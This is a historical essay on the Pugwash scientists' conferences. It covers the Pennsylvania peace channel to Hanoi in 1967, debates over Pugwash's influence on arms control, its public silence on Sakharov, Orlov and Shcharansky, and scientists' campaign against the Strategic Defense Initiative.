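In June 1967 Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and a government consultant on Vietnam, attended a small Pugwash meeting in Paris, where the French biologist Herbert Marcovich offered to help open a channel to Hanoi. Officials code-named the channel Pennsylvania. In a 1996 interview quoted in Pugwash History's *McNamara on Pugwash Role in Vietnam* (2009), McNamara confirmed that the meeting had "oddly enough" set off very delicate negotiations.

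Marcovich's most useful contact was his friend Raymond Aubrac, an engineer and former leader of the French Resistance. Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's president, had stayed at Aubrac's house in 1946. In July 1967 the two Frenchmen went to Hanoi, where Aubrac saw Ho and both talked to the prime minister, Pham Van Dong. They brought back word that North Vietnam would negotiate if the United States stopped bombing it, even if Washington did not announce the halt.

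This fitted what American officials were hearing elsewhere. In 1964 Hanoi's conditions for talks had included an American withdrawal. By mid-1967 its only condition seemed to be an end to the bombing, according to *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 4*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war.

Kissinger met Marcovich and Aubrac again on 17 and 18 August and gave them an American offer. The United States would stop the bombing if this would "lead promptly to productive discussions" and if North Vietnam would "not take advantage" of the halt, meaning it would not use the time to send more soldiers and supplies south. The two men thought the offer important enough to take to Hanoi, but they worried that the word "if" made the halt sound too conditional, according to the Office of the Historian's *286. Editorial Note*. The final text referred to an understanding that talks would follow.

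Marcovich and Aubrac never delivered the message in Hanoi. On 20 August American aircraft flew more than 200 attack missions against North Vietnam, more than on any earlier day of the war, and they struck in and around Hanoi over the next two days. Military planners had approved the targets before the offer and had been waiting for better weather. Hanoi refused the two men visas, saying the city was too dangerous. From 24 August Washington suspended bombing within ten miles of the centre to make a visit possible and show it was serious, but the raids had already undermined the offer. On 25 August Marcovich and Aubrac gave the message to Mai Van Bo, North Vietnam's representative in Paris.

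Hanoi answered on 11 September. It objected that the halt still had conditions attached, and that the offer was an ultimatum because it had followed an escalation of the attacks on its capital. Kissinger kept the exchange going through Marcovich for some weeks, but Bo would not meet Kissinger. On 29 September President Johnson made the substance of the offer public in a speech in San Antonio, Texas. On 20 October Bo told the Frenchmen there was nothing more to discuss.

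At the SADS meeting that December, Kissinger explained the problem to the Soviets without describing the channel. He thought an intermediary could say that, as the intermediary understood it, talks would follow a bombing halt and infiltration would not increase. Washington could then tell the intermediary privately that the halt was unconditional, and neither side would lose face. Kissinger admitted that escalating the war while proposing peace had not been helpful, and said the least an intermediary could ask was that the United States not escalate while he was carrying its message. Millionshchikov replied that private attempts at mediation had already failed, and that none could succeed until Washington showed it wanted a solution.

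An essay on the website Almendron argues that Pennsylvania came "tantalizingly close to success", which seems too hopeful, because the two governments never met and still disagreed about whether the halt had conditions. Hanoi was also preparing the offensive that it launched across South Vietnam in January 1968. *International Peace Initiatives* (2025), a chapter in a history of the war, places such efforts among a great many failed attempts by third parties. But the August raids, which Marcovich and Aubrac could not prevent, ensured that nobody would find out how far Hanoi was willing to go. In a 2004 interview excerpted in Pugwash History's *Raymond Aubrac and Pugwash* (2012), Aubrac called the affair "one good chapter in my life".

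### Whether criticising the war helped

Pugwash had criticised American conduct in Vietnam since 1965, but there is little sign that the criticism opened or closed the channel. Hanoi received Aubrac because he was Ho's friend, and Washington used the channel because Kissinger was a US government consultant who could be trusted to report back.

The criticism was more of a handicap for scientists who wanted to influence Washington themselves. The chemist Franklin Long told the Moscow meeting that he had recently offered people in the government a memorandum on Vietnam. They said they would be glad to have his views but already knew them, and he would probably not get far without something new. Long resented this at first, then decided they were right and asked the Soviets to provide something new by mediating.

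In private the criticism could be useful, if only because the Soviets would not discuss anything else without it. They devoted the whole second session to Vietnam and returned to it the next morning. Pyotr Kapitsa compared the Americans to Napoleon in Moscow, who had won his battles but could not control the peasants. The Americans did not defend the war with much enthusiasm, and Doty said that many of them shared the Soviets' horror at it. But he distinguished his own opinion from the government's and the public's, and Kissinger explained why Johnson felt more pressure from people who wanted to win than from those who wanted to leave. A Soviet official who read an accurate report of this discussion would have learned something about American politics that was not in any conference statement.

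The Vietnam War did far more harm than anything scientists said about it. It delayed the SADS meeting by a year and gave Soviet leaders a reason, or an excuse, to put off the arms talks.

### Claims of influence and the evidence for them

Richard Garwin, a participant, thought in 1967 that the conferences had "accomplished almost nothing". That December the Soviet chemist Alexander Vinogradov told the SADS meeting much the same. He said that no Pugwash proposal had been put into effect, and gave the complete test ban and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons as examples. Neither man was hostile to the conferences. Garwin went to Moscow with SADS, as he recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*.

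Most scholars who have studied the missile defence treaty judge Pugwash more favourably. In a 1992 article, the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced the idea of arms control to a community of American specialists who first persuaded their own government and then spread their thinking to the Soviets, partly through Pugwash. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which focuses more on Moscow, Matthew Evangelista argues that the Soviet system gave outsiders few ways to influence policy, but that an idea could have considerable influence once a scientist with access to the leadership took it up. Bernd Kubbig, a German political scientist, called the scientists "communicators" in the title of a 1996 study of Pugwash, SADS and the treaty, a more modest description that is easier to defend.

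These views conflict with Garwin's less than they seem to. He was writing about the conferences, more than four years before the treaty, whereas much of the later case rests on SADS. He was also looking for accomplishments, and a change in what a few Soviet academicians thought worth analysing would not have counted as one in 1967.

Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) surveyed this scholarship for a project on what philanthropy has achieved. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy paid for the project through a grant to the Urban Institute (Karnofsky, *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, 2019). According to a summary on the EA Forum, the review found "relatively strong evidence" that Pugwash played a very important part in both the 1963 test ban and the 1972 treaty. This is hard to accept for the test ban, because so much of the final bargaining went through Norman Cousins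 and the governments themselves. Rubinson also explains that the evidence is difficult to assess because the meetings were private, the organisation was complicated and there is no central archive.

Much of the testimony comes from people with a reason to claim success. Pugwash wrote in its newsletter in 1964 that there was "little doubt" its discussions had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal to keep a minimum deterrent during disarmament, but the passage gives no evidence beyond the similarity of the ideas. Millionshchikov's 1972 report and Rotblat's account of how Western scientists won Millionshchikov over call for the same caution.

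The record of December 1967 is better evidence. Although an American wrote it, it was meant for private use and includes Vinogradov's complaint and the Soviets' objections to the American case. It shows that Millionshchikov had refused to consider limits on defences in 1964 but was willing to study them three years later. According to the CIA report, somebody senior in Moscow had approved the meeting. Neither document shows what Millionshchikov told the leadership afterwards, or whether it changed Brezhnev's or Kosygin's mind.

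## Pugwash's silence on Sakharov and other persecuted scientists, 1973–1989

In 1973, Soviet newspapers began attacking the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Western scientists protested then, and again in 1980 when the government banished him from Moscow. Pugwash's leaders kept working with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, whose members had joined in the attacks, and said very little in public about Sakharov or the scientists in Soviet prisons.

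### Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky

Sakharov joined the bomb project in 1948 and did secret research for twenty years. In *Andrei Sakharov From Exile* (1983), he recalled that taking part in nuclear tests made him want to limit them, which led to a clash with Khrushchev in 1961. In July 1968 his essay on coexistence and intellectual freedom appeared abroad, and officials barred him from secret work. From 1970 his main concern was defending victims of political repression.

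On 29 August 1973 Pravda published a letter from forty members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences denouncing Sakharov. Philip Handler, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sent a forceful letter to his Soviet counterpart. Jerome Shestack, whose human rights league published *Andrei Sakharov From Exile*, credited Handler with helping to end the press campaign. Sakharov won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975 and remained a member of the Soviet Academy.

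Two less famous scientists fared worse. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to check whether the Soviet Union was keeping the human rights promises it had made in the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 agreement among 35 states. Anatoly Shcharansky, a young computer scientist who wanted to emigrate to Israel, joined the group. The police arrested both men in early 1977. In 1978 Soviet courts sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile, and Shcharansky to thirteen years on a false charge of spying for the United States.

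On 22 January 1980, weeks after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, police seized Sakharov on a Moscow street. A prosecutor told him that he had lost his state awards and would have to live in Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. There was no trial. A policeman guarded his door around the clock, and he could not leave the city or exchange letters with foreigners, even about science. Sakharov thought that his statement about Afghanistan was the immediate cause but that officials had long been planning the move. The decree on his awards was dated 8 January, according to *Sakharov in exile, January-April 1980* (2023), the online edition of a report in the underground journal *A Chronicle of Current Events*.

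### What Pugwash said in public

Two days before Sakharov's arrest, 33 participants from 19 countries had finished a Pugwash workshop in Geneva on nuclear forces in Europe. In Pugwash's January newsletter, Director-General Martin Kaplan called keeping channels open "a primary task" and warned against the "hot emotionalism" of the public, the media and some politicians. He had Afghanistan in mind, and may have written this before he heard about the arrest.

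That excuse does not apply to the April issue of the Pugwash newsletter. In the editorial, Kaplan discussed two recent meetings and the coming summer conference but did not mention Sakharov. On the next page, Joseph Rotblat congratulated Pugwash's president, the chemist Dorothy Hodgkin, on her seventieth birthday and remarked that few scientists had the courage to "speak out against iniquities and social injustice".

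The Soviet participants made the omission more awkward. Four attended a second Geneva workshop that April, including a member of the Party's Central Committee. The participant list gave the Soviet Academy as the affiliation of two others, the physicist Moisei Markov and Vladimir Pavlichenko, the KGB interpreter from the first conference. In his *Open Letter to the President of the Academy of Sciences*, Sakharov (1980) described how the Academy had treated him the month before. He had asked for help in attending its general meeting, as its rules entitled him to do, and received the answer, "Your participation in the General Meeting is not anticipated." On the eve of the meeting, KGB agents would not even let him board the Moscow train to help his mother-in-law with her suitcases.

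The Council (formerly the Continuing Committee) came closest to addressing the persecution of scientists at Banff, Canada, in 1981. It called in its conference statement for full implementation of the human rights clauses in the UN covenants and the Helsinki Final Act, then added that "the right to survive is the overriding priority". It did not name any persecuted scientists or the governments persecuting them, yet in the same statement it deplored Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor and condemned military regimes for repressing dissenters.

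The Council was much more outspoken about visas. Canada had refused entry to two Soviet participants on security grounds, and the Council protested publicly at the opening. Kaplan wrote in the Pugwash newsletter that the Council would very likely have cancelled the conference with more notice. One of the two participants had attended the first conference and many later ones, which fits Pavlichenko better than any of the Soviet scientists there in 1957. According to Pugwash, the Council was still working on the matter the following February.

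Pugwash had a principle to defend, since it could not hold fair meetings if the host government vetoed participants. But since 1957 Moscow had been choosing which Soviet scientists could attend, and it was now keeping Sakharov from meeting any foreign colleague.

### Two letters and a conference in Warsaw

Sakharov wrote to Pugwash in 1975 and 1982. According to *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, the abstract of a conference paper, he meant the second letter for the 25th anniversary meeting in Canada, but it never reached the meeting and arrived in the West only months later. In it he wrote that the Soviet delegates were "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine", which made the meetings less useful for dealing with international security. He asked Western scientists to apply equal standards to both superpowers and to protect persecuted colleagues.

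The meeting Sakharov wanted to address was held in Pugwash itself, where the Canadian Pugwash Group adopted a statement on the nuclear danger. In his interview with Spencer, Rotblat recalled that Alexander Yakovlev, the Soviet ambassador to Canada, visited the lodge in 1982 when about thirty people were there. This was probably the same gathering. If so, the Soviet ambassador attended the anniversary meeting while Sakharov's letter could not get through. Yakovlev was still a contact worth having, as he later became one of Mikhail Gorbachev's closest advisers.

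That August Pugwash held its main conference in Warsaw, although Poland had been under martial law since December. In January two American groups that campaigned for Soviet Jews had urged mathematicians and computer scientists not to meet in Poland unless the government lifted martial law and freed its prisoners, according to COJS's *Remove Math and Computer Conferences from Poland, Two Groups Urge* (1982). The mathematicians postponed their Warsaw congress by a year.

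Pugwash went ahead with the conference and issued a declaration on nuclear war that 97 Nobel laureates supported. On 8 September, eight days after the conference closed, the Polish government had Pugwash's *The Dangers of Nuclear War* (1982) circulated as an official document at the disarmament talks in Geneva. This let a government that had interned thousands of its citizens present itself as the host of the world's leading scientists.

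The newspapers noticed, and in a letter from Pugwash on 24 September Kaplan told the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson that Warsaw had been "a bruising but necessary affair". He complained of a "malicious article" by the New York Times columnist Flora Lewis, which he attributed partly to her annoyance that somebody had missed an appointment with her. But the letter also shows that he took the damage seriously. He hoped Meselson would come to a lunch with the American committee because "in our present difficulties" he and "Bernie", presumably Bernard Feld, needed support.

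### The charge before the House intelligence committee

In 1980 the US House Intelligence Committee received a report that Soviet delegates were using Pugwash to spread propaganda. The claim most likely comes from the committee's hearings of 6 and 19 February, published as *Soviet covert action (the forgery offensive)* (1980). The hearings dealt mainly with Soviet propaganda and forged documents, so Pugwash was probably a side issue.

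Material from the hearings also spread without its context. In a later memorandum, the CIA complained that Newsweek had based an article almost entirely on the hearings and had quoted a CIA officer's testimony in a way that led readers to think the magazine had interviewed him.

The charge was plausible as a claim about Soviet intentions, since the Academy had told its delegates in 1958 to make propaganda. Pugwash's work on missiles in 1980 is a good test of whether the delegates succeeded. NATO had decided in December 1979 to put 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe, partly in response to the Soviet SS-20. Pugwash groups in several NATO countries lobbied against the plan, and Kaplan thought they might deserve some credit for the Netherlands' and Belgium's hesitation.

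The April workshop recommended that neither side change the balance of nuclear forces in Europe before or during negotiations. According to estimates in the newsletter, the Soviet Union had 60 to 120 SS-20s with three warheads each, while NATO had not yet deployed any of its 572 new missiles. A freeze would have left Moscow with a new weapon that NATO lacked, but it would also have stopped the Soviet force from growing to a projected 450 SS-20s by 1985.

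Moscow could have liked the proposal without having planted it. Many Western Europeans did not want the missiles in their countries, and Rotblat and the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero had asked for limits on Soviet weapons as well. Pugwash's silence on Sakharov probably did more than its position on missiles to make the charge of Soviet influence believable, because anyone could judge the organisation's independence from Moscow by asking what it had said about him.

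### The case for silence and Sakharov's answer

Scientists had founded Pugwash to prevent nuclear war, and in 1980 that task looked urgent. The US Senate had shelved SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and official talks were breaking down. Rotblat and Calogero argued in their workshop paper that arms control had to continue even when political relations were bad. They wrote that if one side abandoned it because of unrelated events, this would imply that an agreement benefited only the other side.

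Sakharov agreed with much of this. He thought that preventing thermonuclear war took priority over other international problems, and he supported SALT II even after his banishment. He is therefore unlikely to have wanted Western physicists to stop discussing missiles with Soviet officials.

Pugwash was also a channel for substantive discussions of arms control. In April 1982 it described its meetings as the only place where experts from both sides could discuss chemical weapons privately and frankly. In a letter apparently written in 1980, Kaplan, Pugwash's Director-General, reported urging Vadim Zagladin, a senior Party official, to get a high-ranking official to declare that the Soviet Union had made no nerve gas for ten years and did not intend to make any. Kaplan found Zagladin "pleasant, tough, with an open attentive ear".

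But in 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons, so the declaration Kaplan wanted would almost certainly have been false. Nobody in Moscow could safely have corrected him in public. This was close to Sakharov's main argument that a closed society is dangerous to its neighbours. He wrote that a democracy debates its weapons and wars beforehand, whereas the world learns of Soviet decisions too late to stop them. In a text that the American Institute of Physics (AIP) printed in June 1981, he argued that free speech and free movement make officials accountable, and that this would have prevented the invasion of Afghanistan.

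If Sakharov was right, his case was part of the problem that Pugwash set out to solve. The argument that Pugwash's mandate was too narrow to cover his case was weak anyway. Pugwash had commented on oil prices, river basins and Israeli air strikes in its Banff statement, and had called for American withdrawal from Vietnam in 1968.

Silence also put at risk the candour that made the conversations worth having. Officials valued reports from Pugwash because they trusted physicists to weigh evidence and disagree honestly, but a Soviet participant who had watched his government banish the country's best-known physicist had a strong reason to agree with official policy, even in private. Pugwash also criticised Western governments by name but not the Soviet one, so its restraint favoured Moscow even if nobody intended it to.

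Soviet members sat on the Council and could not have signed a protest, but this did not prevent individuals from speaking. In May 1981 Jerome Wiesner and Victor Weisskopf, both Pugwash veterans, addressed a conference in New York honouring Sakharov's sixtieth birthday, according to *Partisan Review*'s *Editor's Note* (1981). Pugwash's officers could likewise have distinguished their own opinions from the Council's.

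### Boycotts and talks at the same time

Other scientists were willing to risk their Soviet contacts. After the trials of Orlov and Shcharansky, and again after Sakharov's banishment, thousands of scientists in the United States and elsewhere pledged to limit or stop their cooperation with the Soviet Union. Sakharov himself thought it "permissible and, in many cases, necessary" to interrupt scientific contacts to protect innocent people.

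On 31 January 1980, nine days after Sakharov's arrest, a House subcommittee held a hearing on scientific exchanges. The hearing record, *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 1980), includes a speech by Representative George Brown introducing a bill to limit exchanges because of Sakharov.

*US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union*, published in Nature, reported that the council of the US National Academy of Sciences had voted to suspend joint symposia, seminars and workshops with the Soviet Academy for six months, along with any new initiatives. But the same year the Academy created a committee on international security and arms control, which began meeting Soviet scientists in 1981 and later held talks with Chinese scientists. The Academy continued to discuss nuclear weapons while withholding the ordinary cooperation that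 Soviet laboratories wanted.

Pugwash could not copy this exactly. It had no laboratory visits to cancel, and suspending its meetings would have closed the channel. But it could have copied the open protest, which the Academy's experience suggests Moscow would have tolerated. The Soviet government had its own reasons to keep discussing American missiles.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) tried a third approach. It "adopted" Sakharov and circulated a pledge for individual scientists to refuse exchanges. On 26 February it released a poll of 1,280 members of the US Academy to show that many would sign. FAS said the aim was to deter the Soviet Academy from expelling Sakharov at its March meeting.

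Some months later the Soviet government denied a visa to the federation's director, Jeremy Stone, who wanted to go to Moscow to complain. The federation then told the Soviet embassy that it would not receive its staff unless the ambassador personally asked. But in 1983, when Soviet scientists sent an open letter to the West about missile defence, the federation answered and proposed to send a delegation to Moscow. By then the federation itself thought the cuts in exchanges had gone too far.

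### Whether quiet appeals worked

The best-documented private appeal came from Pyotr Kapitza, who had taken part in Pugwash. He had successfully appealed for a scientist before. When Stalin's police arrested the physicist Lev Landau in 1938, Kapitza wrote asking for his release. A year later he wrote to the head of the government, Vyacheslav Molotov, and Landau was free within days.

In 1980 Kapitza wrote to Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, on behalf of Sakharov and Orlov. Kapitza did not trust the typist, so his assistant typed the letter and delivered it by hand. It did not free either man. Dissidents wanted Kapitza to take a public stand, but he believed in dealing with the powerful in private. Spencer may be right that Sakharov was often unfair to colleagues who worked this way, partly because his isolation kept him from seeing what they did.

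There is more evidence that public pressure worked. In 1981 Sakharov and his wife, Elena Bonner, went on hunger strike until officials let their daughter-in-law join her husband in Massachusetts. Shestack attributed this success to the worldwide support they received. The Soviet Academy never expelled Sakharov, but the federation's poll may have made no difference, since the Academy had not expelled him in 1973 either.

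In January 1983 colleagues of Sakharov in Moscow circulated a letter of advice to foreigners, reprinted in *Andrei Sakharov From Exile*. They claimed that the US Academy's suspension had forced the KGB to stop calling Sakharov a traitor who was finished as a scientist and to insist instead that he had every opportunity to do research in Gorky. They also warned that a visitor who expressed concern only in private would do harm, because officials would cite the visit as proof that the West had forgotten him. They wanted the boycott to continue and could not have read the KGB's files, but they knew the Academy well. Their warning applied directly to Pugwash, whose leaders met Soviet officials several times a year.

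It is unclear whether those leaders raised Sakharov's case privately, and no concession can be traced to them. An appeal by the Canadian physicist Erik Fawcett may have helped. He called for Sakharov's return at a scientists' forum that the Soviet Academy held in Moscow, and the Soviet chemist Vitalii Goldansky told Spencer that he began working for it after that. The conversation continued even though Fawcett had made his appeal in front of Soviet hosts. The forum was not a Pugwash meeting, although Rotblat helped to organise it.

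By then Gorbachev was in power and wanted better relations with the West. Shcharansky left the Soviet Union in a prisoner exchange in February 1986, and Orlov left that October under a deal between Washington and Moscow. In December Gorbachev telephoned Sakharov in Gorky and told him he could come home. Two months later, at another forum in Moscow, Sakharov argued about Reagan's missile defence programme with some of the foreign scientists who had been unable to write to him.

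## Scientists against the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–1995

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to find a way of destroying Soviet missiles in flight, which would make them "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars. Many physicists thought the 1972 treaty had settled the argument about missile defence, but they now had to repeat their case and oppose their own president. Soviet leaders opposed SDI too, so critics could easily revive the old charge that Pugwash scientists repeated Moscow's line.

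### What SDI would have had to do

A long-range missile burns its engines for only the first few minutes of a half-hour flight. It then releases its warheads, which coast through space and fall through the air near their targets. SDI's planners hoped to attack at every stage of the flight, but the first mattered most, because destroying a rising missile destroys every warhead on it. Only a weapon in space, or a beam reflected from a mirror in space, could reach a Soviet missile that early. *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017) describes one plan for hundreds of orbiting lasers that would burn holes in the rockets.

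Such a laser would need enormous power and a very steady aim. A beam that spreads by a millionth of a radian grows a metre wider every 1,000 kilometres, and its targets would be thousands of kilometres away and moving. Any warheads that got past the lasers would be hard to pick out among decoys because, without air to slow it, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead.

The attacker could also change its missiles. According to Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which draws on the papers of a Central Committee official, Soviet designers considered engines that would burn out sooner, coatings to absorb heat, and missiles that would spin so that a laser could not keep heating one spot. They also studied giving each SS-18 missile eight second stages, so that the defence would face eight targets instead of one while the engines were still burning. Most of their ideas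 used proven technology and were relatively cheap, and the Soviet Union could also shoot at the defence's satellites.

Computer scientists objected to the software. It would have to track thousands of objects and assign weapons to them within minutes, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions short of a nuclear war. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel because he believed nobody could ever rely on such a program.

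### Pugwash and the other critics

Pugwash discussed SDI in its workshops and published papers about it, but other groups ran most of the public campaign. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group founded at MIT in 1969, attacked the programme in books and in testimony to Congress. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge to refuse SDI money, and several thousand academic scientists had signed it by 1986. The organisers asked colleagues to take a public stand and give up research grants, which Pugwash never asked of its participants. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lobbied in Washington and also held its own talks with Soviet scientists.

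Some people belonged to several of these groups. Richard Garwin, a veteran of Pugwash and SADS, helped write the Union of Concerned Scientists' critique of SDI. Von Hippel recalled in Physics Today in 1989 that John Holdren, a Berkeley professor, was vice chairman of FAS when it sent a delegation to the Soviet Union in November 1983. Holdren also edited a 1987 volume of Pugwash papers on strategic defences, which included a chapter by two Soviet critics of SDI. Because of this overlap, an opponent could describe the whole campaign as the work of Pugwash and be partly right about the people involved.

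### The Physical Society's study

The American Physical Society (APS), the main professional body for American physicists, tried to provide facts that both sides could use. Its council authorised a study of beam weapons in November 1983. According to Physics Today, the Pentagon's research chief, Richard DeLauer, wrote the next month to endorse an independent study by a group like the APS.

Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, both laser specialists, led the study. Five of the fifteen scientists on the panel came from the US Military Academy or from laboratories that did defence work. A second committee, which included a member from the Livermore weapons laboratory, reviewed the draft. The council had hoped to publish in autumn 1985, but permission to release the text came only in April 1987, after a security review removed some details of how an attacker might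 respond.

The American Physical Society's *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* compared what existing lasers had achieved with what a missile defence would need. It covered fluoride and iodine lasers, which run on chemical reactions; excimer lasers, which fire ultraviolet pulses; and free electron lasers, which draw their light from a fast beam of electrons.

| Laser | Best reported result | Estimated need | Shortfall |
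|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride | Over 200 kilowatts | At least 20 megawatts | At least 100 times |
| Atomic iodine | 5 kilowatts | At least 500 megawatts | At least 100,000 times |
| Excimer | About 10 kilojoules a pulse | At least 100 megajoules a pulse | At least 10,000 times |
| Free electron, at a wavelength of one micrometre | Peak of about 1 megawatt | Peak of 100,000 to 1,000,000 megawatts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |

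The fluoride lasers were closest to the power goal, but their long wavelengths required very large mirrors, so the panel considered them less attractive than the excimer and free electron lasers. Particle beam weapons needed about a hundred times more voltage. The panel accepted that an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, had worked in a test, but nobody had proved that it could be a useful weapon, and its rays could not reach targets below an altitude of about 80 kilometres.

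The panel concluded that, even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research to make an informed decision about whether beam weapons would work. It did not call SDI impossible, but it doubted that stations in space would survive an attack and thought countermeasures might be easier and cheaper than the defence. It noted the problem of testing the software but did not study it in detail, and it left out costs and arms control.

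### Technical criticism as politics

The APS released the study on 23 April 1987. The next day its council adopted a statement in which it urged "no early commitment" to deploying SDI and said the programme should not determine American arms control policy. The council stated that it was going beyond the study. This was open advocacy, but it came so soon after the study that SDI's supporters could attack both as one political act.

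Frederick Seitz, who in the 1960s had wanted some say in the politics of Americans at Pugwash, was chairman of SDI's science advisory committee by 1987. He told Republican members of Congress that the American Physical Society's actions were "a political as well as a scientific declaration", and he compared the decision to publish its directed energy study with the decline of German physics journals under the Nazis. His remarks are in *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), a collection of responses from the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office that ran the programme.

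The office itself was more careful. It praised the technical chapters as an "objective independent appraisal" but called the conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". It pointed out that several members of the panel had not seen the council's statement beforehand. One panel member, Petras Avizonis of the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, told a newspaper that the study had found no basic science that ruled SDI out. He also thought the ten-year estimate was too sweeping, because some technologies were much further along than others.

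SDI's supporters had technical answers too, though some were weak. The office reported that its free electron laser now worked at much shorter wavelengths, but did not give the laser's power, where the panel had found the largest gap. It called the remaining work on particle beams "a modest extrapolation", although its test machine ran at 5 million electron volts and the panel wanted a few hundred million. Seitz complained of errors of up to a hundredfold, all of which made a defence look harder. By the panel's figures, correcting an error of that size might have closed the gap for the fluoride lasers, but not for the others.

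The argument lasted for months. Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman, and 50 colleagues asked Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos to respond to the panel, and Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel then debated ten points in print. Edward Teller, SDI's most famous supporter among physicists, told an interviewer that the society had denied its critics free speech by refusing to print their arguments alongside the study. Bloembergen replied in a letter to The Scientist that Teller's charge "unjustifiably damages" the society. Officials and their allies dismissed the study as political, but they also had to dispute its numbers.

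### Who still had the government's ear

Supporters of missile defence had reached Reagan before the sceptics did. Teller wrote to the president about beam weapons in July 1982, and the historian Peter Westwick (Physics Today, 2008) thinks the letter helped to spark Reagan's interest in missile defence. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, was a Los Alamos physicist whom Teller had recommended for the job. Keyworth learned of the plan only days before the speech but became one of the plan's main defenders. Sceptics had no comparable route to the president. Richard Nixon had abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, partly out of anger at members who had publicly opposed his plans.

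The sceptics still had access to the State Department. In March 1986 Garwin and two other physicists from a National Academy committee briefed officials on the Soviet fear, which Americans tended to overlook, that lasers in orbit could attack targets on the ground. They judged lasers inefficient for starting fires and ineffective against missile silos, and advised that American negotiators could credibly deny any offensive purpose. Reagan said much the same to Gorbachev at the Reykjavik summit that October. This did not reassure Gorbachev, who had already told Reagan that each side would judge a weapon by what it could do. The episode still shows that Garwin could oppose SDI and give the administration advice it used.

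The next year Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser, asked the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell, another sceptic, which SDI tests had to take place in space. Drell answered that some interceptor tests were meant to impress people in the Pentagon and Congress. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the exchange records that Secretary of State George Shultz saw Nitze's memorandum.

The clearest threat to critics was the loss of funding. In 1986 Donald Hicks, then in charge of research at the Pentagon, said he had little interest in funding scientists who spoke out against its aims. This was less of a threat to scientists who had already pledged to refuse SDI grants than to colleagues who depended on other military funding.

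Congress restrained SDI but did not stop it. Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned Reagan that SDI's budget would suffer if the administration reinterpreted the 1972 treaty to allow testing in space. Nunn was defending a treaty that scientists had helped to bring about, but his warning does not show that their technical criticism had persuaded him. According to von Hippel, funding for missile defence continued at about $5 billion a year after Reagan left office. By 1989 the programme had shifted from beams to small rocket interceptors, as Americans came to recognise that beam weapons were a long way off. The panel's technical judgement held up well, but the programme survived by changing technology.

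### Velikhov's advice and the seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Americans' main Soviet contact was Evgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who also advised the Party on advanced weapons. Four friends and colleagues describe his career in a tribute, *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025). Around 1980 he helped review a Soviet plan for orbiting interceptors, which the Party rejected as too costly and vulnerable. In talks connected with Pugwash and SADS, he and Garwin discussed cutting each country's arsenal to 2,000 warheads and then to 1,000.

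After Reagan's speech, Velikhov set up the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. It issued the appeal that FAS answered in 1983, and published studies arguing that a missile defence would probably fail and would tempt both sides to strike first. These studies were useful as propaganda, but Velikhov was giving similar advice in secret. He chaired an official commission that told the Soviet defence industry that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Podvig thinks the commission's conclusions were almost certainly very close to the public ones.

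The Soviet industry wanted a programme of its own anyway. In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved research on a broad range of missile defences and space weapons. One of the main projects was a spacecraft for testing laser equipment. By early 1987 Soviet leaders worried that the spacecraft would undermine their campaign against weapons in space, and officials cancelled its weapons experiments. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit that May.

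Velikhov had more immediate success on nuclear testing. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, but the US government refused to do the same and still doubted that a ban could be verified. That October, Velikhov told von Hippel that Moscow would let foreigners put seismometers around its main test site in Kazakhstan. On 28 May 1986, the Academy signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes a plan for three stations around each country's main test site.

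Some members of the Politburo strongly opposed the project, but the Americans moved fast, and by July seismologists from the University of California were taking measurements less than 200 kilometres from the Soviet site. The black boxes of 1962 would not have needed foreigners living on site. Under the new project, Americans were to stay at the site in rotating teams of two, as Thomas Cochran of the NRDC explained in Papers Past's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*.

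On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed this project's first recording from Kazakhstan on the floor of the House. The House then voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviet Union kept to its own halt. The measure did not become law, and Congress did not order an end to testing until 1992. But the House had seen physical evidence that Moscow would accept monitors, which was harder to dismiss than a conference resolution. Neither Pugwash nor the American government had arranged the monitoring.

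### What changed Gorbachev's mind

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the goal of nuclear disarmament. But Gorbachev would not accept any cuts unless Reagan promised to stay within the limits of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for ten years. Reagan refused, and complained in *National Security Decision Directive 260* that the main purpose of the Soviet package was "killing" SDI.

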